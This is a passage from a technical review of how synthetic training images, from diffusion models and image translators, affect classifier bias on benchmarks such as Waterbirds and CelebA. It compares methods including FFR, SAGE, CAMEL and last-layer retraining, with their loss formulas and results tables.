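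The results for additive balancing fit the shortcut explanation better. Its synthetic images are balanced, so a classifier that can distinguish real from synthetic images should rely on the background mainly in real ones. The gap between balanced and worst-group accuracy was 28 points on real images and only 10 on synthetic ones. However, synthetic images may also be easier to classify, for instance because the animal is large and centered.

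Qraitem and colleagues also plotted the classifiers' features in two dimensions using t-SNE. Real and synthetic images formed separate clusters after uniform or additive balancing and lay closer together after FFR. The researchers take the separation as a sign that classifiers trained on mixed real and synthetic images use different features for each source.

Real and synthetic images can form separate clusters in a classifier's feature space even when the classifier has not learned to use an image's source as a shortcut. In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used a classifier trained only on real photographs of cats and dogs to compute the features of images from FastGAN, a GAN designed for small datasets. For breeds with 20 training photographs, the generated images formed tight clusters away from the real ones. The classifier had never seen a synthetic image,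 so it could not have learned this shortcut. Gupta and Brown attribute the clusters to mode collapse, in which a GAN keeps producing nearly the same few images.

Their accuracy results are ambiguous in the same way. They added 500 generated images to each of eight rare breeds and none to the other 29, so every synthetic image showed a rare breed. With FastGAN, the accuracy gap between common and rare breeds grew from 12.8 to 15.4 points, as expected if the classifier had learned a source shortcut. But the gap also grew to 14.8 points when they added rotated, blurred and recolored copies of real photographs. With images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, the gap shrank to 11.1 points, though three training runs were too few to establish that improvement.

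The last piece of evidence comes from saliency maps, which show the regions that influence a prediction. Qraitem and colleagues made theirs with RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the prediction changes. For classifiers trained on mixed data, the maps highlighted a man's feet, the floor and the bottom of a couch, and in synthetic images they highlighted mistakes such as a paw with three toes. For FFR's classifier, they highlighted the dog. These are a few selected images from the most biased version of the dataset. Attention to the floor is ordinary reliance on the background, and only the toes suggest that the classifiers used generator artifacts. RISE is also badly suited to finding fingerprints, because a pattern that covers the whole image remains when any one region is hidden.

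A direct test would change only the source. One could take a real test image of a landbird on land, add the generator's traces by compressing and rebuilding it with the generator's autoencoder, and check whether the prediction changes to "waterbird". The bird and the forest would stay the same, so a systematic switch would be strong evidence of a source shortcut. Qraitem and colleagues did not run this test.

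Results from other methods suggest that uneven sources in the training set, and the shortcut they create, are at most a partial obstacle to a classifier's accuracy on real images of rare groups. The translated images of Goel and colleagues exactly reverse the original correlation: 98% of those on water show landbirds, and 85% of those on land show waterbirds. Adding them to ordinary training gained only 4 points. *DDB* produces a similar pattern but reached 93.0% worst-group accuracy. Judging by the images it selects, about 96% of its edits on land show waterbirds before filtering.

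### Domain shift as a rival explanation

Synthetic images can also be less useful than real ones because they look different or show the class inaccurately. Features learned from them then transfer poorly to photographs, even if the classifier never uses an image's source (synthetic or real) to predict its label. This difference between training and test images is called domain shift.

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, found that synthetic images can be much less useful for training than real ones even without a source shortcut. They fine-tuned CLIP either on images from Stable Diffusion or on real images retrieved from Stable Diffusion's training data. Each fine-tuning set had a single source, so CLIP could not use the source to predict the class. On a test of recognizing aircraft models, 139,000 synthetic images raised accuracy from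 64.9% to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved photographs raised it to 82.7%. Geng and colleagues attribute the gap to low-level artifacts such as blur, and to errors in the details that distinguish the classes.

Domain shift also fits the results of *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026). The study added 40,000 demographically balanced synthetic scan slices to between 500 and 58,499 real ones. It scored disease classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With all the real slices, adding the synthetic ones raised the score on the worst of ten age and sex subgroups from 0.17 to 0.33. With only 500 real slices, adding them hurt performance, which the study attributes to the difference between synthetic and real images overwhelming the small real sample. The balancing was additive,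 so the theorem applies to the biased real slices, but the worst subgroup still improved when there was enough real data.

The NICO experiments of Liang and colleagues are harder to interpret. Plain prompts and DecoupleGen added the same number of images to the same groups, so the association between source, context and label was the same. Yet only DecoupleGen's images raised worst-group accuracy. In a separate test on everyday scenes, DecoupleGen's images lay closer to real images in a map of image features. Closer images should transfer better, but their source should also be harder to detect, so either effect could explain the gain in accuracy.

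One experiment is evidence against the simple view that visible traces drive the shortcut. Qraitem and colleagues applied pixelation, blur and noise to the synthetic faces for UTKFace, which should make their source obvious. If that view were right, methods that mix real and synthetic images should lose much more accuracy than FFR. Worst-group accuracy fell by 7.0 points with uniform balancing, 7.3 with additive balancing and 5.6 with FFR. These differences are small compared with the standard deviations of 4 to 13 points. Perhaps the networks could already recognize undamaged synthetic images easily, or perhaps they relied little on the source.

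Measuring the total loss in accuracy from using synthetic images requires a control that replaces them with real ones. *An Optimization Framework for Denoising Generation* (2026) includes this control. Its main task has 100 real cats, 900 synthetic cats and 1,000 real dogs, and the control has 1,000 real cats. The classifier recognized 11.8% of cats in the test set when trained with only the 100 real cats, and 79.2% when trained with 1,000. Any shortfall from 79.2% is the loss from using synthetic cats instead of real ones. Measuring how much of that loss comes from the shortcut would also require adding the generator's traces to the dog images.

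### Synthetic images first, real images second

FFR avoids mixing the sources by training in two stages:

1. Generate the same number of images for every group, with prompts of the form "A photo of" followed by the attribute and the class, and train the whole network on them. Neither the background nor the source predicts the label in this set.
2. Fine-tune the whole network on the real images, either by ordinary training or with a method such as GroupDRO.

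All images within a stage come from the same source, so the source can't help predict the label. But the real images in the second stage are still biased, and the network may learn to use the background again. FFR relies on the first stage to give the network a starting point that it doesn't drift too far from in the second.

Qraitem and colleagues tested each part of the schedule on SpuCo Animals:

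| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Real only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Real, then synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic, then real (FFR) | 72.6% | 83.4% |

FFR, which trains on synthetic images and then real ones, does 13 points better on the worst group than training in the reverse order. The reverse order did no better than mixing the two sources by uniform balancing, which reached 59.5%. So separating the sources can't explain FFR's advantage on its own. It also matters that training ends on the kind of image used in the test, as one would expect from domain shift.

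The balance of the synthetic images also matters. On CelebA-HQ, a set of high-quality celebrity portraits, the task was to recognize smiles, with gender as the spurious attribute. Averaged over five levels of bias, from 90% to 99.9%, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images. Pretraining on synthetic images with the same bias as the real ones raised it to 69.6%, and balanced pretraining raised it to 82.3%. Nearly half of the gain therefore came without correcting the imbalance. When the prompts left out gender, accuracy was 77.6%, probably because Stable Diffusion's defaults were uneven. A generator that omits part of what the prompt specifies would weaken FFR in the same way.

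FFR also outperformed mixing when the network was a vision transformer, reaching 82.8% on the same task, compared with 64.9% for uniform balancing and 60.1% for additive balancing.

The comparison may somewhat favor FFR. Qraitem and colleagues say they chose learning rates between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-7}$, but the supplement lists second-stage rates as low as $10^{-9}$ for FFR and none below $10^{-7}$ for the other methods. At such low rates the weights hardly change. This protects what the network learned from the synthetic images, but makes it less clear what the second stage contributes. It may act through batch normalization, which rescales the network's signals using running averages over the training images. On SpuCo Animals, these averages could adjust to real photographs even if the weights barely changed.

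### Combining FFR with GroupDRO

GroupDRO can also counter a source shortcut if it treats real and synthetic images as separate groups. On Waterbirds, that doubles the number of groups from four to eight. Some remain tiny, such as the 56 real waterbirds on land, and with uniform balancing the group of synthetic landbirds on land is empty. GroupDRO can't upweight an empty group, so every synthetic image with a land background would still show a waterbird. With FFR, GroupDRO needs only the original four groups, because it runs on the real images alone.

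Averaged over the three datasets and all bias levels, methods of this kind raised the worst-group accuracy of additive balancing from 52.6% to 69.0%. FFR reached 70.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, and using GroupDRO or resampling in the second stage added about 3 points. FFR's pretraining improved GroupDRO by 13 points and DFR by 4, compared with using no synthetic images. DFR may have gained less because it already uses balanced real images.

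Basu and colleagues later kept FFR's training order but retrained only the last layer on real images. With plain Stable Diffusion images, their version did 2.4% better on average.

### Giving every image the same traces

Another option is to leave the traces in the synthetic images and add them to the real ones. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder can compress each real photograph and expand it again, without any prompt or noise. The result looks almost identical to the original but has passed through the same decoder as a generated image.

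The idea has a precedent in *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts* (2018), which trained a network to recognize images with damaged content. The method passed the undamaged images through the same autoencoder to keep the network from detecting the decoder's traces instead of the damage. Work on detecting fake images suggests that this gives real images much of the generator's fingerprint. *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images* (2019) found that real images rebuilt by a GAN-style generator looked similar to the originals but gained the generator's frequency patterns. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024), a detector trained only on real images and their reconstructions could recognize images from various text-to-image models.

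Rebuilding the real images should therefore remove one of the easiest ways to tell real images from synthetic ones. It would not remove differences in content, such as three-toed paws, centered objects or tables under wine glasses. It could also blur the small details that distinguish one bird from another. A classifier trained only on rebuilt images would otherwise be tested on untouched photographs, so the test images might have to go through the autoencoder too. None of these studies tested the approach on rare groups.

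Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, leave the images as they are and penalize the classifier for using the edited parts. For a photograph whose background an editor has changed, they compare the two versions pixel by pixel and make a mask $M$ that equals 1 where little changed, which should be the object. They then add to the training loss

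$$L_{\text{PG}}=\bigl\lVert(1-M)\odot\nabla_{x}f_y(x)\bigr\rVert_2^2$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the classifier's score for the correct label. The gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter that score, so the penalty teaches the classifier to ignore both the new background and any artifacts in it. It doesn't cover traces on the object. If the editor passes the whole photograph through an autoencoder, the bird acquires a faint fingerprint too, and the mask counts those pixels as unchanged. Pasting the original bird back after the edit would remove that trace. For edits that replace the bird itself, the penalty would have to be reversed, because the region the classifier should look at is then the synthetic one.

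## How many synthetic images to add and where in training

A generator leaves traces in its images that can mislead a classifier. How much they do so depends on which groups the generated images belong to, how many there are, and which training step uses them. SAGE helps separate these choices because Luo and colleagues use one generator to make both extra images for training the whole network and a small balanced set for retraining the last layer.

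### Giving small clusters more images

Each cluster of training images has its own token in SAGE's fine-tuned generator, and every token starts with the vector for the word "photo". Fine-tuning adjusts these vectors along with LoRA's corrections, and it samples small clusters as often as large ones. The prompt also names the class, so the token mainly has to represent whatever else the cluster's images share. In the examples shown, changing only the token changed the background behind a bird or the gender of a blond person.

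SAGE then samples clusters in inverse proportion to their size. Within a class, the basic rule is

$$P(k)=\frac{N_k^{-1}}{\sum_j N_j^{-1}}$$

where $N_k$ is the number of real images in cluster $k$. Suppose the waterbirds form one cluster of 1,000 images on water and another of 50 on land. The land cluster's probability is $(1/50)/(1/50+1/1000)=0.952$. SAGE generates as many images as the dataset already has, here 1,050, so about 1,000 would go to the land cluster and 50 to the water cluster. Both would end up with 1,050.

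This exact balance occurs only with two clusters. The same rule would bring clusters of 1,000, 100 and 10 images to 1,010, 200 and 1,010, so the middle cluster would be much smaller than the other two.

A large group that splits into many clusters causes a worse problem. If the 1,000 waterbirds on water formed 20 clusters of 50, each would look as rare as the land cluster, and 95% of the generated images would show water. SAGE therefore merges clusters of the same class whose learned tokens are unusually similar, and uses the size of the merged group:

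$$P(k)=\frac{1}{|G|}\cdot\frac{N(G)^{-1}}{\sum_{G'}N(G')^{-1}}$$

Here $G$ is the merged group containing cluster $k$, $|G|$ is the number of clusters in $G$, and $N(G)$ is the number of real images in $G$. The sum covers the merged groups of all classes. If all 20 water clusters merged, the land cluster's probability would return to 0.952.

The table shows the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on the combined images, without retraining the last layer. Both kinds of generated images double the size of the dataset.

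| Training images | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Real and generic ("a photo of" the class) | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Real and SAGE | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |

SAGE's advantage over generic images on Waterbirds comes mostly from fine-tuning the generator. With the fine-tuned generator, sampling clusters in proportion to their size gave 75.6%, sampling them equally gave 76.1%, and sampling them in inverse proportion to their size gave 77.5%. Proportional sampling leaves the rare groups about as rare as before, so its 5-point lead over generic images can't come from better balance. The 2 points added by inverse sampling are weak evidence that balance helps, because these runs used one random seed and ordinary training varied by about 4 points between seeds.

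### Whether all groups should be the same size

Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, study this question for two classes and two groups of people, which gives four combinations. They measure the gap between the two groups' true positive rates. If the generator is accurate enough and certain other conditions hold, adding synthetic data until every combination is as large as the largest one reduces this gap.

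The generator's errors matter most in the combinations that receive the most images. Written with image counts, the total error is

$$\epsilon=\sum_c\frac{n_{\max}-n_c}{4\,n_{\max}}\,\epsilon_c$$

where $n_c$ is the number of real examples in combination $c$, $n_{\max}$ is the largest such number, and $\epsilon_c$ measures how far the generated examples are from the real distribution, from 0 to 1. With unlimited training data, error on a balanced test set exceeds the lowest possible error by at most $2\epsilon$. On Waterbirds, the weight for waterbirds on land is 3,442/13,992, or about 0.25. If a fifth of those images were wrong and everything else were perfect, $\epsilon$ would be about 0.05, and the classifier could lose up to 10 points.

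Equal numbers also don't guarantee equal accuracy, since one group may be harder to classify. Ma and colleagues therefore search for the best amounts of synthetic data. Their method starts with none and changes the amount for one combination at a time, using cross-validation on real data to find the change that most reduces the gap. It rejects any change that lowers accuracy too much.

In a simulation with SMOTE, which makes new examples by interpolating between real ones, the gap was 28.0 points without synthetic data, 21.4 with full balancing and 14.5 with the search. Accuracy was almost the same with full balancing (75.6%) and the search (75.3%). The search also beat full balancing on criminal-justice records, but Ma and colleagues did not test it on images. On Waterbirds, three-fold cross-validation would leave about 19 waterbirds on land per fold, so one bird would change the measured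 accuracy for that group by about 5 points.

### How many images are enough

Luo and colleagues varied the number of SAGE images on Waterbirds. Adding about 1,200 lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.2% to 65.9%. With 2,400 it was back at 73.2%, and with 4,795 it reached 77.5%. They did not try more, so the experiment doesn't show where the gains stop. More images would have taken little extra compute, since making the 4,795 took about one GPU-hour, compared with 16 for fine-tuning the generator.

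The initial drop is hard to explain, and it may be noise from using one seed. Theory predicts a different pattern. Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Data*, find that test error should first fall and then rise as the share of synthetic data grows. For kernel regression, a method that fits smooth functions, the best number of synthetic examples grows as

$$M^*\asymp\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mathcal{D}}\right)^{\frac{4r}{16r+1}}N^{\frac{12r+1}{16r+1}}$$

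where $N$ is the number of real examples, $\sigma^2$ the noise in their labels, $\mathcal{D}$ the mismatch between the generator and the truth, and $r$ a constant that depends on the kernel. As the mismatch approaches zero, the best number grows without limit. The exponent of $N$ is less than 1, so a larger real dataset calls for relatively less synthetic data. With $r=2$, ten times as many real examples would justify only 5.7 times as many synthetic ones.

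Shidani and colleagues confirmed the U-shaped error on small photographs and brain scans. Their theory is about average error, so it gives no direct recommendation for a rare group.

Ma and colleagues also prove a limit on how much adding synthetic data can help. No method can estimate the true-positive gap of the ideal balanced classifier with a worst-case error that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of real examples. The proof assumes that all information about the task comes from those examples, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images of many other birds.

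The sample-count test in *DDB* found little effect from adding more images. It varied the number of edited faces added to CelebA, with these worst-group accuracies:

| Non-blond women added | 2,000 blond men | 3,000 blond men | 4,000 blond men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 86.6% | 85.6% |
| 2,000 | 87.1% | 86.8% | 86.7% |

The results differ by at most 1.5 points, or about three of the 180 blond men in the test set. Doubling the number of added blond men had no consistent effect. Yazdan Parast and colleagues conclude that an appropriate number works best, but the differences are too small to show what that number is.

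DDB's training loss may explain why the count matters so little:

$$L=L_{\text{train}}+\gamma_1L_{\text{gen1}}+\gamma_2L_{\text{gen2}}$$

Each of the last two terms averages the loss over the generated images of one class in the batch. The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, which Yazdan Parast and colleagues tune on validation data, therefore determine how strongly the generated images influence training. Adding more images increases variety but does not increase the weight of their loss term.

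### A generated set for the last layer

SAGE also uses generated images in place of the balanced real set that DFR needs. The generator makes the same number of images for every merged group, 16 on Waterbirds and CelebA and 6 on MetaShift. This gives sets of 624, 752 and 132 images.

Luo and colleagues compared this with real images, using a network trained only on the original data. They simplified DFR for both, using one balanced subset and no $\ell_1$ penalty, a term that pushes many weights to zero. Standard DFR, as *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes it, averages the results from ten random balanced subsets and tunes the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues use the penalty because a small balanced set has few images relative to the number of features. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with published results for standard DFR in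 the last row.

| Images used for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, size fixed in advance | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| Generated, best of three sizes | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Real training images, same groups and counts | 80.8% | 69.0% | 67.9% |
| Real validation images, simplified DFR | 89.7% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Real validation images, standard DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |

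Generated images outperform real validation images by up to 20 points on CelebA, but only with simplified DFR. Standard DFR reaches 88.3% with real images, so the 62.8% from simplified DFR is poor evidence against them. Luo and colleagues suggest that the low score reflects chance in drawing one small subset from the large groups, and that their generated set also covers more of the variation within each group. On MetaShift, the generated set did about as well as standard DFR, which is a good result because the real validation images show the same shelves as the test images and the generator never trained on them.

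The generated set does 5 to 10 points better than real training images. Image quality may not explain the whole gap, because DFR works less well with images the network has already trained on.

The size of the generated set affects results, but larger sets are not consistently better or worse. On Waterbirds, sets of 312, 468 and 624 images gave 84.1%, 88.6% and 85.9%. CelebA also did best with the middle size. On MetaShift, 44 images gave 62.6%, worse than not retraining at all, while 132 gave 73.4%. Choosing the best size requires group labels, so the first row of the table is the fairer estimate for someone without them.

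Most of SAGE's improvement comes from this last-layer step. On its own, it raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points on Waterbirds, 35 on CelebA and 9 on MetaShift, while adding generated images to ordinary training raised it by 4 to 6 points. Using both gave worst-group accuracies of 89.5%, 85.7% and 79.1%, respectively.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the added training images improve the network's features. They always retrained the last layer on real validation images and varied only the data used to train the earlier layers. Adding generated images improved results by 0.6 points on Waterbirds (standard deviation 1.0), 18.5 on CelebA and 7.9 on MetaShift. The Waterbirds result fits the earlier finding that the network already learns to recognize the birds through ordinary training.

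### Features from generated images, last layer from real ones

Basu and colleagues reverse DFR's order. They train the network on balanced generated images, then retrain only its last layer on all the biased real images. Each batch of real images contains equal numbers from both classes, but the groups remain unbalanced because most of the waterbirds are still on water. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) also distinguishes balancing classes from balancing groups.

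Freezing the features limits how much bias the real images can restore. Qraitem and colleagues instead fine-tune the whole network in FFR's second stage, which makes the result depend more on the learning rate. With images from plain prompts, the frozen version scored 2.4 points higher than FFR on average, but the difference varied widely by dataset. It did 5.1 points better on Waterbirds and 7.5 better on CelebA, but 5.4 worse on UTKFace.

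Basu and colleagues also compared their schedule with training on real and generated images together. All three rows use images from Clustered DreamBooth.

| Schedule | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| All real images mixed with balanced generated ones | 77.9% | 48.3% | 74.8% |
| Mixture with equal group sizes | 79.1% | 46.7% | 70.4% |
| Generated images first, then last layer on real ones | 88.1% | 84.1% | 76.0% |

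The first row is very close to SAGE's results for mixed training, 77.5% on Waterbirds and 49.8% on CelebA, even though the two methods generate images differently. Mixed training still did poorly on CelebA when the groups were equal in size. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in appearance between real and generated images. A source shortcut could also explain it, but the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

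The last-layer step does not always help. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points after training on images from plain prompts, but by less than 1 point after training on images from Clustered DreamBooth. On UTKFace, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 points with plain-prompt images and raised it by 9 with Clustered DreamBooth images. Worst-group accuracy fell on all three datasets when this step used only a balanced subset of the real images, probably because that discards so much data. On CelebA, where the balanced subset still has about 5,500 images, fine-tuning the whole network on it raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 88.8%.

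Generated images can also prepare a network for GroupDRO. Basu and colleagues tested this on the datasets in which 99.9% of the real training images follow the spurious correlation:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO on real images | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| Generated images first, then GroupDRO on real ones | 81.8% | 64.4% |
| Generated images first, then last layer on real ones | 84.2% | 81.8% |

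Training on generated images before applying GroupDRO improved its results by 58 points on Waterbirds and 37 on CelebA. But retraining only the last layer did another 17 points better on CelebA. Fitting the few real blond men left in the training set may have undone some of what the network learned from the generated faces.

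## Training on pairs that should receive the same prediction

Most of the methods above treat each generated image as one more labeled example, even when it was made from a particular photograph. Suppose the training set contains a gull over the sea and the same gull in a forest, both labeled "waterbird". A classifier could get both right by using the sea in the first image and memorizing the second as an exception. Adding a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the two predictions encourages the classifier to ignore whatever changed between the images, here the background.

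For a linear classifier this effect is exact. Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, describe each image by a list of features $x$, which the classifier scores as $\theta^\top x$. Requiring the same score for both images in a pair means that

$$\theta^\top(x-x')=0$$

The weights must therefore be perpendicular to the difference between the images. Each pair rules out one direction, so a few good pairs can be enough. In a simulation with 20 spurious features, a classifier trained with 20 perfect pairs was as accurate as one trained directly on the test distribution.

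### CAMEL's training loss

Goel and colleagues apply this idea to a whole network in the second stage of CAMEL, after CycleGAN has translated the training images. For each image $x$, they use one generated version $\tilde x_z$ for every group $z$ in its class, including the image's own group. The loss has three parts.

The first is a variant of GroupDRO that takes the worst group within each class and averages over the classes:

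$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SGDRO}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{y=1}^{C}\ \max_{z\in Z_y} L_z$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $Z_y$ the set of groups in class $y$, and $L_z$ the average classification loss on the training images of group $z$. Suppose the average loss is 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.5 for landbirds on water, 0.8 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. GroupDRO's objective is 0.8, the loss of the worst group. CAMEL's objective averages the worst group loss in each class, which gives $(0.5+0.8)/2=0.65$, so the loss on landbirds on water also contributes.

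The self-consistency loss compares the predictions for the $k$ generated versions with their average $\tilde m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\in Z_y}\text{KL}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_z)\,\Vert\,\tilde m\big),\qquad \tilde m=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{z\in Z_y}f_\theta(\tilde x_z)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The translation-consistency loss compares the prediction for the original photograph with the same average:

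$$\mathcal{L}_t=\text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\Vert\,\tilde m\big)$$

The full objective adds half the sum of these two losses, averaged over the training images and multiplied by a penalty strength $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAMEL}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SGDRO}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_s+\mathcal{L}_t\big]$$

For example, suppose the classifier gives a generated gull on water a waterbird probability of 0.9, and the same gull on land 0.3. The average is 0.6, so

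$$\mathcal{L}_s=\tfrac12\Big[\underbrace{0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.4}}_{0.226}+\underbrace{0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.6}+0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.4}}_{0.184}\Big]=0.205$$

If the original photograph gets 0.95, the translation-consistency loss is 0.333. At $\lambda=100$, the value Goel and colleagues chose for Waterbirds, this one gull adds about 27 to the loss, far more than a typical classification error does.

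The self-consistency loss compares generated images only with each other. Both versions of the gull carry traces of the generator, so those traces are less likely to explain a difference in predictions than when a photograph is compared with an edit. The translation-consistency loss is meant to make the classifier ignore artifacts that the generator adds to all its images. Neither loss depends on whether the predictions are correct. A classifier that labels every bird a landbird with the same confidence has zero consistency loss, and only the classification loss penalizes it.

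### What the theorem guarantees

Goel and colleagues also prove a bound on how much the predictions can depend on the group. It concerns the coupled sets $[X]$ described earlier, such as one gull on water together with its exact counterpart on land. The quantity of interest is the mutual information $I(\hat Y;Z\mid[X])$, which measures how much the prediction $\hat Y$ reveals about the group $Z$ once the gull is known. It is zero if the background never affects the prediction and at most $\ln 2\approx0.693$ with two groups. For two groups per class,

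$$I(\hat Y;Z\mid[X])\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_s}+\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{CG}}^{1}}+\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{CG}}^{2}}\Big)^2\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CG}}^{1}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CG}}^{2}$ are the generator's losses for the two groups.

The left side equals the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions for the two real members of each set. The self-consistency loss is the same divergence for the two generated members. The square root of this divergence satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between the predictions for the real gull on water and the real gull on land is at most the sum of three other distances. The first is between the predictions for the real and generated gulls on water, the second is between those for the generated gulls on water and on land, and the third is between those for the generated and real gulls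 on land. The self-consistency loss measures the second. The generator's losses bound the first and third, because predictions for a real and a generated image can't differ by more than the images themselves do.

If all three losses are 0.01, the bound is $(0.1+0.1+0.1)^2=0.09$, which is a useful guarantee. The bound weakens quickly when translation is poor. If the self-consistency loss is zero and each generator loss is 0.173, the bound is 0.69, the largest value the mutual information can take. With larger generator losses, the bound guarantees nothing about real images, even if predictions on generated images are perfectly consistent.

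The bound also doesn't apply directly to the trained system. The proof measures the generator's loss with a discriminator that sees a real image and its generated version together, but the experiments used a standard CycleGAN, whose cycle and identity losses compare pixels.

Tests with other translators nevertheless fit the idea that translation quality limits the benefit. On Waterbirds, adding images from the variant Augmented CycleGAN to ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 63.1%, almost 10 points below training without them. CAMEL's second stage raised this to 84.9%, only 1 point above GroupDRO on real images. With the original CycleGAN, the lead over GroupDRO was 5 points. On CelebA, images from StarGAN v2 gave 65.9% with ordinary training and 80.7% with the second stage, compared with 82.2% for GroupDRO.

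### How strong the penalty should be

Goel and colleagues varied the penalty strength on Waterbirds and tried other ways of making the pairs. Ordinary augmentation includes rotations, flips, color changes and hiding part of the image. In the third row, the pairs are existing images from different groups of the same class, such as a mallard on water and an unrelated gull on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

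| Source of the pairs | $\lambda=20$ | $\lambda=50$ | $\lambda=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN translation | 82.03% | 83.33% | 89.06% |
| Ordinary augmentation | 87.50% | 88.54% | 79.17% |
| Unrelated images of the same class | 74.22% | 71.88% | 74.22% |
| CycleGAN and ordinary augmentation | 89.06% | 90.62% | 53.45% |

Only the translated pairs gave better results at the highest penalty strength. Ordinary augmentation may change colors that help identify a bird, and a strong penalty then pushes the classifier to ignore those colors. Pairs of unrelated images never worked well, since they differ in much more than the background.

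When each method uses its best penalty, translated pairs lead ordinary augmentation by only half a point, 89.06% against 88.54%, so the table doesn't establish that they are better. Nearly all the percentages match averages of three runs on 128 images. This suggests that they come from the validation set, which has 133 waterbirds on each background, and not from the test set. If so, half a point is a difference of less than one bird per run.

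The exact formula for the consistency loss seems to matter less than its strength. Replacing CAMEL's loss with either of two earlier ones lowered worst-group accuracy, by 2.5 points in one case and 0.8 in the other.

### Correcting the network before each training step

A fixed penalty can be too weak early in training and too strong later. Surner and colleagues, whose 124 background-swapped pairs worked well on Waterbirds without minority images, adjust it as training proceeds. They describe each image by a matrix $R$ whose entries give each feature's contribution to each class score. For a batch $I$ of pairs, the alignment loss is the average distance between the two matrices in a pair:

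$$\mathcal{L}_A=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_i\lVert R_i-R_i'\rVert_F$$

A second term keeps the matrices of birds from different classes at least a fixed distance apart, so the network can't satisfy the first term by treating all images alike. Each training step makes one update to reduce the sum of these two terms, then another to reduce the classification loss. If the share of pairs with conflicting predictions exceeds a threshold, the method shrinks the second update to a fraction of the first, such as a tenth.

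The method needed few pairs, reaching a worst-group accuracy of 83.9% with 40 pairs and 87.0% with 1,208. When Surner and colleagues trained on the classification and alignment losses without rescaling, accuracy was 33.1%, below the 37.9% of ordinary training. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of the adaptive schedule, because they didn't test a stronger alignment loss, and CAMEL's results depended heavily on the strength of that loss. They also appear to have left out the term that separates the classes. On CelebA the two versions were much closer, at 72.2% and 74.7%, with standard deviations of 5 to 9 points.

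The alignment loss doesn't use labels, which should help when some of them are wrong. In a test on colored digits with 25% of the training labels flipped, accuracy on correctly labeled test images was 94.6% (standard deviation 4.1), compared with 97.5% without flipped labels.

### Learning features from four backgrounds

A large network could still give matching predictions for a pair by memorizing both images. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* compares features instead of predictions, and does so before the network has seen any bird labels.

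FLUX-Fill first paints four backgrounds around each bird. For Waterbirds, the prompts describe an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. Pretraining then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a batch of $B$ birds and two different versions of each.
2. Apply light random changes to all $2B$ images, and pass each through the network and a small additional network to get a list of 128 numbers, $z$.
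3. Make the two lists for the same bird similar to each other and unlike the lists for all other birds.

The contrastive loss for step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SSL}}=\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{m=1}^{2B}-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_m,z_{p(m)})/\tau)}{\sum_{n\neq m}\exp(\text{sim}(z_m,z_n)/\tau)}$$

where $p(m)$ is the other version of the same bird, sim is cosine similarity and $\tau=0.2$ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar images.

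A batch might contain four images, showing a gull and a warbler each on a lake and in a forest. If the network mainly represents the bird, the image of the gull on the lake might have a similarity of 0.8 to the gull in the forest and 0.2 to both warblers, which gives it a loss of 0.09. If the network mainly represents the background, the same image might have a similarity of 0.8 to the warbler on the lake and 0.2 to the other two images, which raises its loss to 3.1.

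Some pairs are less informative than this. With two water prompts and two land prompts, a third of the possible pairs show the same kind of background twice, such as ocean and lake. The loss also separates any two different birds, even two gulls, so class labels have to be introduced later.

After ten passes through the data, the method discards the small network and adds a classification layer. It trains for two passes with equal weight on each group, then switches to GroupDRO for four more. Early layers learn at a tenth of the classification layer's rate and the last block at half, which protects the pretrained features.

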